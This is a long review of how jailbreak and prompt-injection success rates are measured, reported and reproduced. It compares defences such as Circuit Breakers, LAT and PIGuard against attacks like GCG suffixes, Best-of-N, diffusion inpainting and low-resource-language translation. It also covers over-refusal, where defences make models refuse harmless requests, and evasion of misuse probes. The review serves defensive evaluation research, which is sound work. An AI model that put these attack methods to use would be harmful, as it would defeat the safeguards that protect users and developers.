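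Automated attacks have since broken two of these defences more often than Scale's testers did. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) ran five attacks on 100 JailbreakBench requests, again with Llama 3 8B. One attack, inpainting, uses a diffusion language model to write natural-looking prompts. MixAT is another form of adversarial training, and DAT is Hu and colleagues' own method. The last column gives the share of prompts answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

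| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

GCG and PAIR success rates against Circuit Breakers and LAT are still about as low as they were in 2024. The 2024 measurements were accurate for those attacks but didn't predict how well a different kind of attack would work.

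The 94% may be too high, since Hu and colleagues used StrongREJECT's judge, which can count many failed attacks as successes. But the same judge counted no Best-of-N successes against LAT, so it wasn't counting failed attacks as successes indiscriminately.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with automation again in 2025, on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. At least one of over 500 contestants succeeded in each scenario, while an automated search with up to 800 queries succeeded in 69% of them. The contestants' combined 100% is therefore a best-of-K rate with a very large K. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

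The results differ greatly depending on whether submissions or scenarios are counted. The scenario that tested a defence called MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning counts as broken, although only 0.4% of submissions succeeded.

### Claimed and re-measured rates

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. Only two of the 12 defences concern jailbreaks. An attacker model trained against each defence reached 98% on HarmBench against RPO, the optimised safety text discussed earlier, and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

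The table sets these and other re-evaluations beside earlier results. The 2024 entries are there for history.

| Defence | Earlier ASR | Later ASR | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers, attacked through its embeddings (2024) | Under 20% | 100% | Details of the same type of attack |
| CYGNET (2024) | 0% | 70% | Human testers and several turns |
| Circuit Breakers (2025) | 8% | 100% | Attacker trained against the defence |
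| MetaSecAlign, against prompt injection (2025) | 2% | 96% | Search with feedback instead of fixed prompts |
| LAT (2026) | 10% | 94% | New type of attack, different requests and judge |

The earlier figures for Circuit Breakers in 2025 and for LAT are Li and colleagues' "any of six" rates, not the developers' own claims.

The first row is the cleanest comparison because the type of attack stayed the same. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to an existing attack and did no further tuning. The attack alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, so it requires the model's weights, which users of a chat program don't have. Schwinn and Geisler say the result may not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks.

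In the 2025 tests on Circuit Breakers, the attacker model improved its prompts partly by using the HarmBench classifier's score. An attack optimised this way can learn to fool the classifier. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason, which makes the 100% success rate more credible than an automated score alone would.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as the share of safe prompts that a model refuses fully or partly. One safe prompt in XSTest is a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops.

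Suppose a defence makes a model refuse a random 80% of all requests. It would cut a 50% attack success rate to 10%, which looks like strong protection, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The model would also stop answering 80% of the harmless requests it used to answer.

*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a defence called SAGE, combined with a decoy image, on models that accept images. The combination brought the attack success rate (ASR) of Gemini models close to zero, but those models then refused between 76% and 100% of harmless requests. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one type of encoded request, it gave an ASR of 5% and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 62% to 22%. A reader who saw only the ASRs would think the defence worked about equally well on both.

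LAT is a less extreme case. In Hu and colleagues' test, it reduced the share of XSTest prompts answered from 66% to 44%, a fall of one third. Refusing a random third of all requests would have lowered GCG's success rate from 39% to 26%. LAT lowered it much further, to 9%. Against the five attacks together, however, LAT lowered the success rate only from 100% to 94%.

Circuit Breakers appears to avoid this drawback, since it answered 67% of XSTest prompts. But its developers used XSTest in training, so Hu and colleagues don't consider the figure comparable with the others. Overlap between training and test data is therefore a problem for measuring helpfulness as well as robustness.

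Ordinary benchmarks can miss over-refusal. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), Self-Reminder and RPO led to refusals on fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions on average. On XSTest, an over-refusal test, the refusal rate was 12% without a defence, and they raised it by 8 and 16 percentage points respectively. Beyer and colleagues criticise many defence papers for reporting only ability benchmarks, although an over-refusal test needs just one response per prompt.

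Refusal rates on harmless prompts also depend on which prompts are used. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the model refused 39% of one set of 100 harmless prompts but 86% of 400 prompts from OR-Bench. Some of that difference may reflect ambiguous prompts. Beyer and colleagues cite an OR-Bench prompt asking for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, which a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse.

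Researchers need to measure ASR and over-refusal with the same settings, because most defences have a setting that trades one for the other. Suppose a filter's strict threshold gives an ASR of 5% and makes the model refuse 40% of harmless requests, while its lenient threshold gives an ASR of 30% and a refusal rate of 5%. A paper that took the ASR from the strict threshold and the refusal rate from the lenient one would report 5% for both, though neither threshold gives that result. The same problem can occur if the two tests use different system prompts or temperatures.

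### Defences that held up

Defences can still give some protection against stronger attacks. In Hu and colleagues' tests, LAT and MixAT cut the success rate of the Best-of-N attack from 99% to 2% or less. Judging by their general methods, neither defence had been trained on the random text changes that Best-of-N uses. With DAT, no single attack succeeded more than 32% of the time, and the combined success rate of all five attacks was 36%. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the combined rate was 18%.

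DAT's result needs an independent test, though, because Hu and colleagues trained DAT on prompts from inpainting, the kind of attack that broke the other defences. A version trained on those prompts without the usual adversarial training limited inpainting's success rate to 23%, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88% of requests.

Nasr and colleagues' results also show that some defences partly worked, when defended and undefended models are compared under the same search. The table shows attack success rates on 80 prompt-injection scenarios, with the share of ordinary tasks completed in brackets.

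| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed prompts | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% (74%) | 0% | 75% (72%) |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% (75%) | 0% | 47% (76%) |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% (39%) | 0% | 49% (54%) |

The fixed prompts never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so that test could not show whether any defence helped. Under the search, Spotlighting, which marks trusted text, made no difference on Gemini but lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points (unpaired 95% interval about 13 to 43). This drop doesn't fit Nasr and colleagues' statement that prompting defences "offer no robustness improvement beyond the undefended model". However, they ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs. They also expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini, but they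 didn't test this.

PIGuard, a filter, lowered the rate on both models but also cut the number of ordinary tasks they completed, nearly halving it on Gemini.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) evaluates probes, which are small classifiers that here detect misuse from a model's internal activations. Optimising the attack raised its success rate only from 20% to 26%, and several rounds of adaptation did no better than repeating the first round. The probes may be hard to evade, or the optimiser may be weak, and this result can't show which. The attack also succeeded 20% of the time before it was optimised, so the probes aren't a very strong barrier.

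### What a defender can claim after a finite test

If an attack fails on all 240 requests in a test, its true success rate on similar requests is probably below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. That limit accounts for chance in which requests were tested, but not for a different attack, a larger budget or a tester who knows how the defence works. The reported attack success rate against CYGNET rose from 0% to 70% when those conditions changed.

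Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A defender can still make a limited claim, for example that a defence lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47% against a search with feedback and up to 800 queries, and that it did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. Unlike a claim that the defence is "robust to jailbreaks", this claim can stay true after someone finds a better attack.

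A defender may also be able to claim that attacks take more work. Among successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues deliberately don't study how hard each defence is to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a day of computation on ordinary hardware can break it, but they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A provider that mostly faces casual misuse may reasonably value a defence even if it wouldn't stop an expert.

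*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared four defences in a small test on two models. A safety reminder reduced the ASR most, and paraphrasing the user's prompt seemed to raise it on Mistral 7B. The paper describes both findings as provisional and lists repeating the tests with more prompts and models as future work.

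## Which settings do papers and developers leave out?

To check a published attack or defence result, readers need the settings used to produce it. Reviewers have counted how often researchers leave out some of these settings. The best count is for the target model's version, but the main reviews include no counts for random seeds or system prompts.

### The version of the target model

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Fifty-three of them gave too little detail to identify the exact model used, and another nine had this problem in part of their work. None of these 62 papers discussed it. A name like "GPT-4" can refer to several dated versions, or snapshots, and an open model may come in several levels of compression. Only 38 of the 72 papers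 studied the security or safety of language models themselves, and not all of those were about jailbreaks, so the share of jailbreak papers with this problem may differ.

To see how much the version matters, Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in each model's system prompt and made about 1,000 attempts per model to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against the January 2024 one. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure. The choice of snapshot mattered less for GPT-4o, since the attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less against all three snapshots.

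Stating the compression level isn't always enough either. On Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights, the attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time on Ollama's copy and 29.6% on the copy from TheBloke, another distributor. Several of the percentages for TheBloke's copies fit 98 attempts better than the stated 1,000, but even with 98 attempts, a 26-point gap is far too large to be chance.

### Counts from two literature reviews

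Hong and colleagues checked which settings each of 12 earlier benchmark studies had kept the same for all the methods it compared. All 12 used the same requests. Only four kept decoding settings, such as temperature and response length, even partly the same. None gave every attack the same helper model, and none gave every judge the same underlying model. The zero for judges overstates the problem, because five of the 12 studies used only one judge and had nothing to match. These figures are only indirect evidence about reporting, because a study can fix a setting without reporting it, or report a different value for each attack.

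Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. They write that 20 of the 28 used only success rate to evaluate attacks, though their table shows 18. Seven measured the tokens or time an attack used, and 13 compared their judge with human labels. None measured whether an attack's result was stable across runs. Seven of the 28 are surveys, which may not have run any attacks.

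Xu and colleagues propose a measure of stability to fill this gap, but it doesn't capture repeatability well. They run an attack several times on each request, calculate a success rate for each request, and take the standard deviation of those rates. This mostly shows how much the requests differ in difficulty. An attack that always succeeds on half the requests and never on the other half gives the same results in every run, yet it gets 0.5, the worst possible value. An attack that succeeds half the time on every request gets a value near 0, the best possible, although its result on any request can change from one run to the next.

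In both reviews' tables, only the reviewers' own study has a mark in every column. The reviewers presumably chose the columns partly to show what their work adds, so the tables are more useful as lists of neglected settings than as a ranking of earlier studies.

### Settings in the code

A setting missing from a paper may still be in its code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that papers often don't fully specify default values, prompt formatting and retries, but that the official code usually does. How much this helps depends on whether the code is available and works.

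Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for official repositories for papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination that came out between November 2022 and November 2024. They found accessible ones for 27 of 31 benchmark papers, but for only 168 of 382 other papers (44%). A much larger share of the methods in Xu and colleagues' review had open code (28 of 34 attacks and 16 of 20 defences), but that review covers representative methods, which are probably better known and better maintained than average.

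Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 24 contained code. Two researchers independently tried to run the example scripts in each of these, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. Taking the better result for each repository, 12 ran as downloaded, nine ran after changes and three never ran. The paper's figure of 61% for repositories that need modification also includes the benchmarks without code. Half of the repositories with code didn't run as downloaded.

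Only five of the 24 repositories had an installation guide that worked without problems and listed every version needed. The most common problems were mismatched library versions and scripts that pointed to missing files. Two research groups may fix such a script in different ways and then both report results under the same benchmark name.

Working code may also leave out the most important calculation, that of the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers often defined this rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often didn't calculate it, but they give no count. Researchers usually can't fix this later unless they logged every response. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

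The table gives the closest count for each setting. Wan and colleagues' figure comes from their review of 76 red-teaming papers. "No count" means none of these reviews includes one.

| Setting | Closest count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | No count, but none of 28 works measured stability across runs | Xu and colleagues |
| Temperature | 4 of 12 studies kept it the same, at least in part | Hong and colleagues |
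| Response length | 4 of 12, counted together with temperature | Hong and colleagues |
| System prompt | No count | |
| Judge prompt and version | No count, but 23 of 76 papers gave no definition of harmfulness | Wan and colleagues |
| Steps | No count, but 7 of 28 works measured tokens or time | Xu and colleagues |
| Retries | No count | |
| Model snapshot | 53 of 72 papers did not identify it | Evertz and colleagues |
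| Request subset | No count of papers that explain their choice | |
| Library versions | 5 of 24 repositories had a complete guide | *Benchmark of Benchmarks* |

Papers may often report a setting even when nobody has counted how many do. Many state their temperature, for example, but the share of jailbreak papers that omit it is still unknown, even though temperature can greatly change a best-of-K rate.

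### How researchers choose requests

Beyer and colleagues give three common reasons for using only part of a request set, sometimes as few as 40 requests: saving computation, concentrating on harder requests, and removing poor ones. A random subset only adds noise to the success rate, whereas a subset of hard requests lowers it.

If an attack would succeed on 160 of HarmBench's 400 text requests (40%), a random sample of 50 requests would usually give a success rate between 27% and 53%, while a hand-picked sample could give anything from 0% to 100%. A reader who sees only "50 requests from HarmBench" can't tell whether the sample was random or hand-picked, or check whether a defence was trained on the same requests.

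Small subsets save less computation than they seem to, because a fair comparison with an older attack requires rerunning it on the new subset. Each paper that chooses its own requests therefore creates work for later researchers, who can't run the older attack on the same requests if the list is unpublished.

A paper's choice of test requests can also make a rate unrepresentative, even when the paper documents that choice. Hong and colleagues built their test from 50 requests that models often answered without any attack and 50 that they rarely answered. This is a sensible way to test attacks and defences together, but it makes the average rate at which models answer without an attack depend as much on the selection as on the models.

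Developers also select which requests to test. For the safety tests reported in its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI removed StrongREJECT examples on which all the models were consistently safe. This makes differences between models easier to see, but raises every model's failure rate above what the full set would give.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI says that lower refusal rates for those earlier models are therefore expected. This means the test favours the new model. For example, two equally robust models might each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with 50 failures in common. On a test set made up of the 100 prompts that broke the older model, the older model would fail on all of them and the newer one on half. Astra may well be more robust, and OpenAI has other evidence for this, but the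 size of the gap on this set is hard to interpret.

Some jailbreak tests include requests that don't belong there. Beyer and colleagues point out that AdvBench, which was meant to contain only clearly harmful requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal in some places and legal in others. The 160 requests in Chu, Liu and colleagues' benchmark include even milder ones, such as questions about how adult content creators manage their online presence and about the subscription model of adult websites.

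The same benchmark's political category led to a misleading conclusion about OpenAI. The benchmark paper reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on political activities. By Chouldechova and colleagues' reading, only one of the category's ten requests clearly broke the policy, so a model that refused that request and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90%.

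### What developers state in system cards

Developers know all the settings of their own tests, so their system cards could be more complete than papers. The table shows what OpenAI states in the robustness section of the GPT-6 Astra card and what VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. A dash marks a setting that VentureBeat doesn't mention.

| Test | Attempts | Judge | System prompt | Reasoning setting | Safeguards |
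|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, fixed jailbreak prompts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Off |
| Astra, multi-turn jailbreaks | Varied | Criteria only | Not stated | Not stated | Off |
| Astra, internal indirect injection | Average per query | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Astra, Gray Swan injection test | 1, 10 and 15 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | On |
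| Opus 4.6, injection through a graphical interface | 1 to 200 | – | – | Extended thinking on | Off and on |

OpenAI reports confidence intervals for the fixed prompts and discloses that the jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product. It also says that a model passes the multi-turn test only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks, so the failure rate is a best-of-n rate.

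The missing reasoning setting is harder to excuse, because OpenAI evidently records such settings and is willing to publish them. For several alignment tests in the same card, it says the models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and for its deception tests it says it left out the standard developer prompt.

Two injection results for Astra can't be compared directly without knowing how many attempts each one counts. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, in which the malicious instructions come from outside content, the model resisted an average of 99.79% of attacks per query, so 0.21% succeeded. On 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate was 8.5% with 15 attempts allowed per scenario. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% each would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, so the number of attempts explains part of the difference. The rest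 must come from the attacks or from other settings.

The Gray Swan figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol is 27.0%. OpenAI describes the Astra version in this test as "safeguards-enabled" but doesn't say whether Sol's safeguards were on. If they were off, the difference between the two results combines the effect of the safeguards with improvement in the model itself.

Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, injection attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. A system card that gave only one of these numbers, without its settings, could make the model look fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on which it gave.

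The figures that reach the public most easily tend to be reported with the fewest settings. In its article on the path to Astra, OpenAI writes that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence omits the number of attempts, the judge and the state of the safeguards.

A summary can also favour the best result. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic highlights that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injection attacks, and Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both statements can be true if they concern different tests. Simula also found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5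 and regards the problem as common to the leading developers.

Comparing cards over time is harder still. OpenAI warns that a new card's figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. It has also retired two injection tests because recent models do too well on them. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5's resistance to injection partly with a new benchmark. Replacing a saturated test is reasonable, but readers then can't compare successive models on the same test.

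### Why settings go missing

Authors seldom explain why they left a setting out, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The most familiar reason is page limits. Xu and colleagues moved the details of their models, datasets, attacks and judges to an appendix "due to main page limits". But an appendix or a repository has room for a seed and a system prompt, so page limits better explain why settings are hard to find than why they are missing.

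Unnoticed defaults are probably a more common cause. A researcher who never changes a library's chat template or token limit may not think of either as a choice. Mistakes in these settings often produce no error message, as with the missing whitespace token in GCG's target string. Large developers make configuration mistakes too. OpenAI misconfigured the Astra card's original runs on HealthBench, a health benchmark, and revised the results 19 days after publication.

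Closed interfaces make some settings impossible to report. Hong and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 where the provider let them set one. Providers can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for instance, lists an update to GPT-6 Luna dated October 29, 2026. Hong and colleagues therefore treat results on hosted models as measurements at a particular time. Researchers can still record the date and the most specific model name available, and those testing open models don't face the limits of a closed interface.

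Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold a working attack prompt or a harmful answer, and it may also justify secrecy about a safeguard that attackers could learn to evade. The judge's version and the number of requests would hardly help an attacker, so fear of misuse is a poor reason to withhold them. Researchers also don't seem to apply this caution consistently. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found 1,803 jailbreak responses in JailbreakBench's public collection, and only 6% of the 31 benchmarks had suitable ethical guidance in their repositories.

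Researchers also get little reward for careful documentation. Benchmark papers with runnable code were cited more than those without accessible code, but citation counts were not significantly related to code quality or maintenance. These are correlations, and the most-cited papers also tended to have prominent authors. Beyer and colleagues see a similar problem with shared evaluation software, which could record settings automatically. Many researchers find the shared tools inflexible or unreliable and write their own code instead, while maintainers get too little academic credit to keep improving the tools.

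## What happens when published attacks are run again?

Another team may not get the same attack success rate even when a paper lists every setting. Researchers can check this by running the original code or by rebuilding the attack from the paper. They can also test the attack under new conditions, such as a newer model or a stricter judge. All three are often called reproduction, but a lower rate means something different in each case.

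Suppose a paper reports a 60% attack success rate and a second team gets 45%. If the team ran the original code, the difference may be due to chance, a different library version or a change in a hosted model. If the team rebuilt the attack, it may also have missed a detail the paper leaves out. If it tested a different model, the attack may work less well on that model, and the original 60% may still be correct.

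Running the original code also repeats its mistakes. If the code leaves out Llama 2's whitespace token, a second team that runs it will get a similar success rate, but both rates will be too low.

### Jailbreak Foundry

Jailbreak Foundry, which Fang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses AI agents to rebuild attacks. One agent reads the paper and writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The agents took an average of 28 minutes per attack. They could read the original code, but didn't run it, for 22 of the 30 attacks, and had only the paper for the other eight. Fang and colleagues then tested each rebuilt attack, matching its paper's settings as far as they could.

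The rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones on average, which Fang and colleagues describe as high fidelity. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, but the positive and negative gaps nearly cancelled out in the average. The average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.9 points. The paper gives 5.7 because three of its printed differences don't match the two rates beside them.

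| Rebuilt rate compared with published rate | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Within 5 points | 18 |
| 5 to 10 points away | 6 |
| More than 10 points lower | 2 |
| More than 10 points higher | 4 |

Chance could explain much of this. Seventeen of the 30 rebuilt rates are even whole numbers, such as 64% and 86%, which would fit tests of 50 requests. If every rebuilt attack were as strong as the original, and the two teams had used separate sets of 50 requests, the average gap would still be about 5 points. With samples of that size, only SATA-MLM's gap would have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and one such result among 30 attacks is unsurprising.

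That calculation probably overstates the role of chance, since some teams will have used the same requests and some original tests were probably larger. Small tests also can't confirm that a particular rebuilt attack is faithful to the original. If both versions score 85% on 50 requests, the confidence interval for the difference is 14 points either way.

### How the average came out near zero

The average over all 30 attacks is more precise, with a 95% interval of about −3 to +3 points, but the procedure pushed it upward. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and repaired the code, and the system kept the new version only if its rate was at least as high as before. Six attacks went through this repair. Fang and colleagues report that the average gap for these six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points, though the final rates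 in their results table give −5.7. Without the repairs, the average over all 30 would have been between −1.5 and −1.8 points.

None of the four attacks that beat their published results by more than 10 points went through a similar check, even though an attack that works much better than the published one is also a poor reproduction. SATA-MLM, which hides keywords of the request, rose from 68% to 88%. Fang and colleagues explain that their version retries more effectively and sticks more consistently to the main hidden keyword.

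Error handling may also have raised some success rates. If a call to a language model keeps failing, the system drops that request from the calculation. With 50 requests, 36 successes and five dropped requests, the rate would be 80% instead of 72%. An attack called PUZZLED has a rate of 79.2%, which fits 38 successes out of 48. If two of 50 requests were dropped, counting them as failures would make the rate 76%.

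The average change is also near zero because decreases and increases largely offset each other. When rerun, the 15 attacks with published rates of at least 90% scored 3.2 points lower on average, and the other 15 scored 3.7 points higher. Some of this is unavoidable, because an attack at 96% has little room to rise. But one would also expect this pattern if some of the highest published rates were partly due to luck or a favourable choice of configuration.

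The claim of high fidelity also covers a limited range of settings. Fang and colleagues matched one setting per paper, usually the newest GPT model in its main results table, and did not check the paper's results on other models. For three attacks, they used GPT-4o in place of the original human judges. The study leaves out white-box attacks, which need access to a model's internals, so it does not cover GCG or the token-level mistakes that can change GCG's success rate by almost 30 points.

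Within those limits, the results are good evidence against the suspicion that most published success rates for black-box attacks are invented or badly wrong, but weaker evidence that any particular rate is accurate to within ten percentage points.

### What the code adds to the paper

To find out how much the original code helps, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The table shows the rates for each attack, which imply slightly different averages of 66.3% and 87.1%. The rates in the third column come from subtracting the reported gains.

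| Attack | Published | Paper alone | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100% | 51.4% | 100% |

All five attacks were stronger when built with the code than from the paper alone. This brought GTA closer to its published rate but moved the other four further from theirs. The 20-point average gain probably doesn't apply to attacks in general, because Fang and colleagues picked some of the five attacks for having overshot the most in the main test.

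GTA's paper fell well short of what was needed to reproduce the attack, which places the request in a game-theory scenario that runs over several turns. The original code is 2,559 lines long. Repositories like GTA's supplied defaults, prompt formatting and retries that were missing from the papers, along with longer background text for the roles and strict rules for the output format. EquaCode's paper was enough to reproduce its attack, which is mostly a template and took the agents only 118 lines to implement.

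The result also depends on the system that rebuilds the attack. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planning agent's model with Kimi K2.5, GTA's rate fell from 100% to 46%, even though the agents still had the code. Removing the planner lowered the rate only to 94%. For ReNeLLM, five altered versions of the system produced rates between 54% and 66%. All five were closer to the published 58.9% than the full system's 72.4% was, though Fang and colleagues treat them as losses from the full system.

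Rebuilt code can match the original and still produce a different success rate. The repair agent found that the core logic of an attack called ISA already agreed with the original code, yet its success rate stayed 16 percentage points too low. Fang and colleagues suspect that message formatting, token limits and the behaviour of the provider's interface caused the gap. They also compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand, scoring each match out of 16. TrojFill scored 15, but its success rate was still 9.5 percentage points too low. In their conference slides, they describe such spot checks as "not an exhaustive trace proof" for all 30 attacks.

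### The re-runs behind StrongREJECT

Earlier re-runs gave much worse results. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. Their example response seemed to contain bomb-making instructions but was cut off partway. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports a 2024 re-run of the attack in which the full responses were "generally vacuous or incoherent".

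"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using its own set of 313 requests. Most scored well below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them, and only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. PAIR and a persuasion attack did best. The paper concludes that developers often exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work.

These were mostly tests under new conditions, though, with different requests, newer models and a stricter judge. The measure also changed. An average StrongREJECT score of 0.4 could come from perfect answers to 40% of the requests or mediocre answers to all of them, so it isn't the same as an ASR of 40%. The low scores therefore don't show that the original researchers miscounted.

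A further experiment helps explain the gap. The researchers sent the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, any drop in its scores had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. Counting every non-refusal as a success therefore overstates the effectiveness of these jailbreaks most.

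Later tests of translation disagree. Chu and colleagues found that requests in Zulu succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4, twice the 38% for plain requests. They instructed their judge to reject bare translations, so the common error of counting these as successes is unlikely to explain the result. On Vicuna, Zulu succeeded only 18% of the time, compared with 52% for plain requests, probably because the model understands Zulu poorly. The 2.7% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues measured for translation on small open models is therefore less surprising, and it is weak evidence about GPT-4.

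The two studies' results for GPT-4 itself still conflict. The studies used different languages, requests and definitions of success, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

### GCG suffixes on other models

The 2023 paper that introduced GCG reported that a suffix optimised on one model could jailbreak others, and many readers took this to be generally true. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) reproduced some of the original results, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but found that suffixes did not generally transfer when tested on 13 open models.

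One replication used the same groups of source models as the original paper and optimised three suffixes for each group. It measured how much each suffix raised the success rate above that of the plain request. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average rise was zero. Suffixes optimised on either Llama 2 7B or Llama 2 13B didn't work on the other. Of three suffixes optimised on both models together, two produced no harmful responses even from those models.

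Their judge, the first Llama Guard, probably missed some successes, since it missed 61% of successful attacks in *JailbreakBench*'s comparison of judges. But with that error rate, a true rise of 50 points would still have been measured as about 20, rather than zero. The result also doesn't conflict with the 91% that GCG reached on Llama 2 7B in Beyer and colleagues' test, because each request there got its own suffix, while here one suffix had to work on 25 requests.

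Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper, supports this conclusion. It found that suffixes transferred both within and between models, but that transfer depended on the model, the request and the suffix. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which is less cautious, than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama.

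*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG suffixes for prompt injection, a threat related to jailbreaking but different from it. Suffixes optimised on Qwen3 4B succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models in most cases, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher's conclusion about whether the attack transfers could therefore depend on which models they tested.

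### When the target model changes or disappears

Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models because a provider may patch a closed one without telling anyone. Outsiders also can't see a closed model's filters or system prompt. If an old attack fails on a closed model, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the model has changed.

Chu and colleagues ran 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. On February 16, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" switched from a June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. After the switch, every attack except PAIR became less effective on GPT-3.5, and the human-written jailbreak prompts largely stopped working. The GPT-4 snapshot stayed the same throughout, and its results changed little.

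The same benchmark's main table reports a 99% success rate for AIM, one of those human-written prompts, on "gpt-3.5-turbo". That figure probably dates from before the switch. A reader who ran AIM under the same model name a month later would have failed to reproduce it, even if the original measurement was accurate.

Chu and colleagues also saw small fluctuations after the switch and suspect further unannounced updates. Each test used 160 requests, so sampling noise alone could move the results by several points. The fluctuations are therefore much weaker evidence of a change than the February drop.

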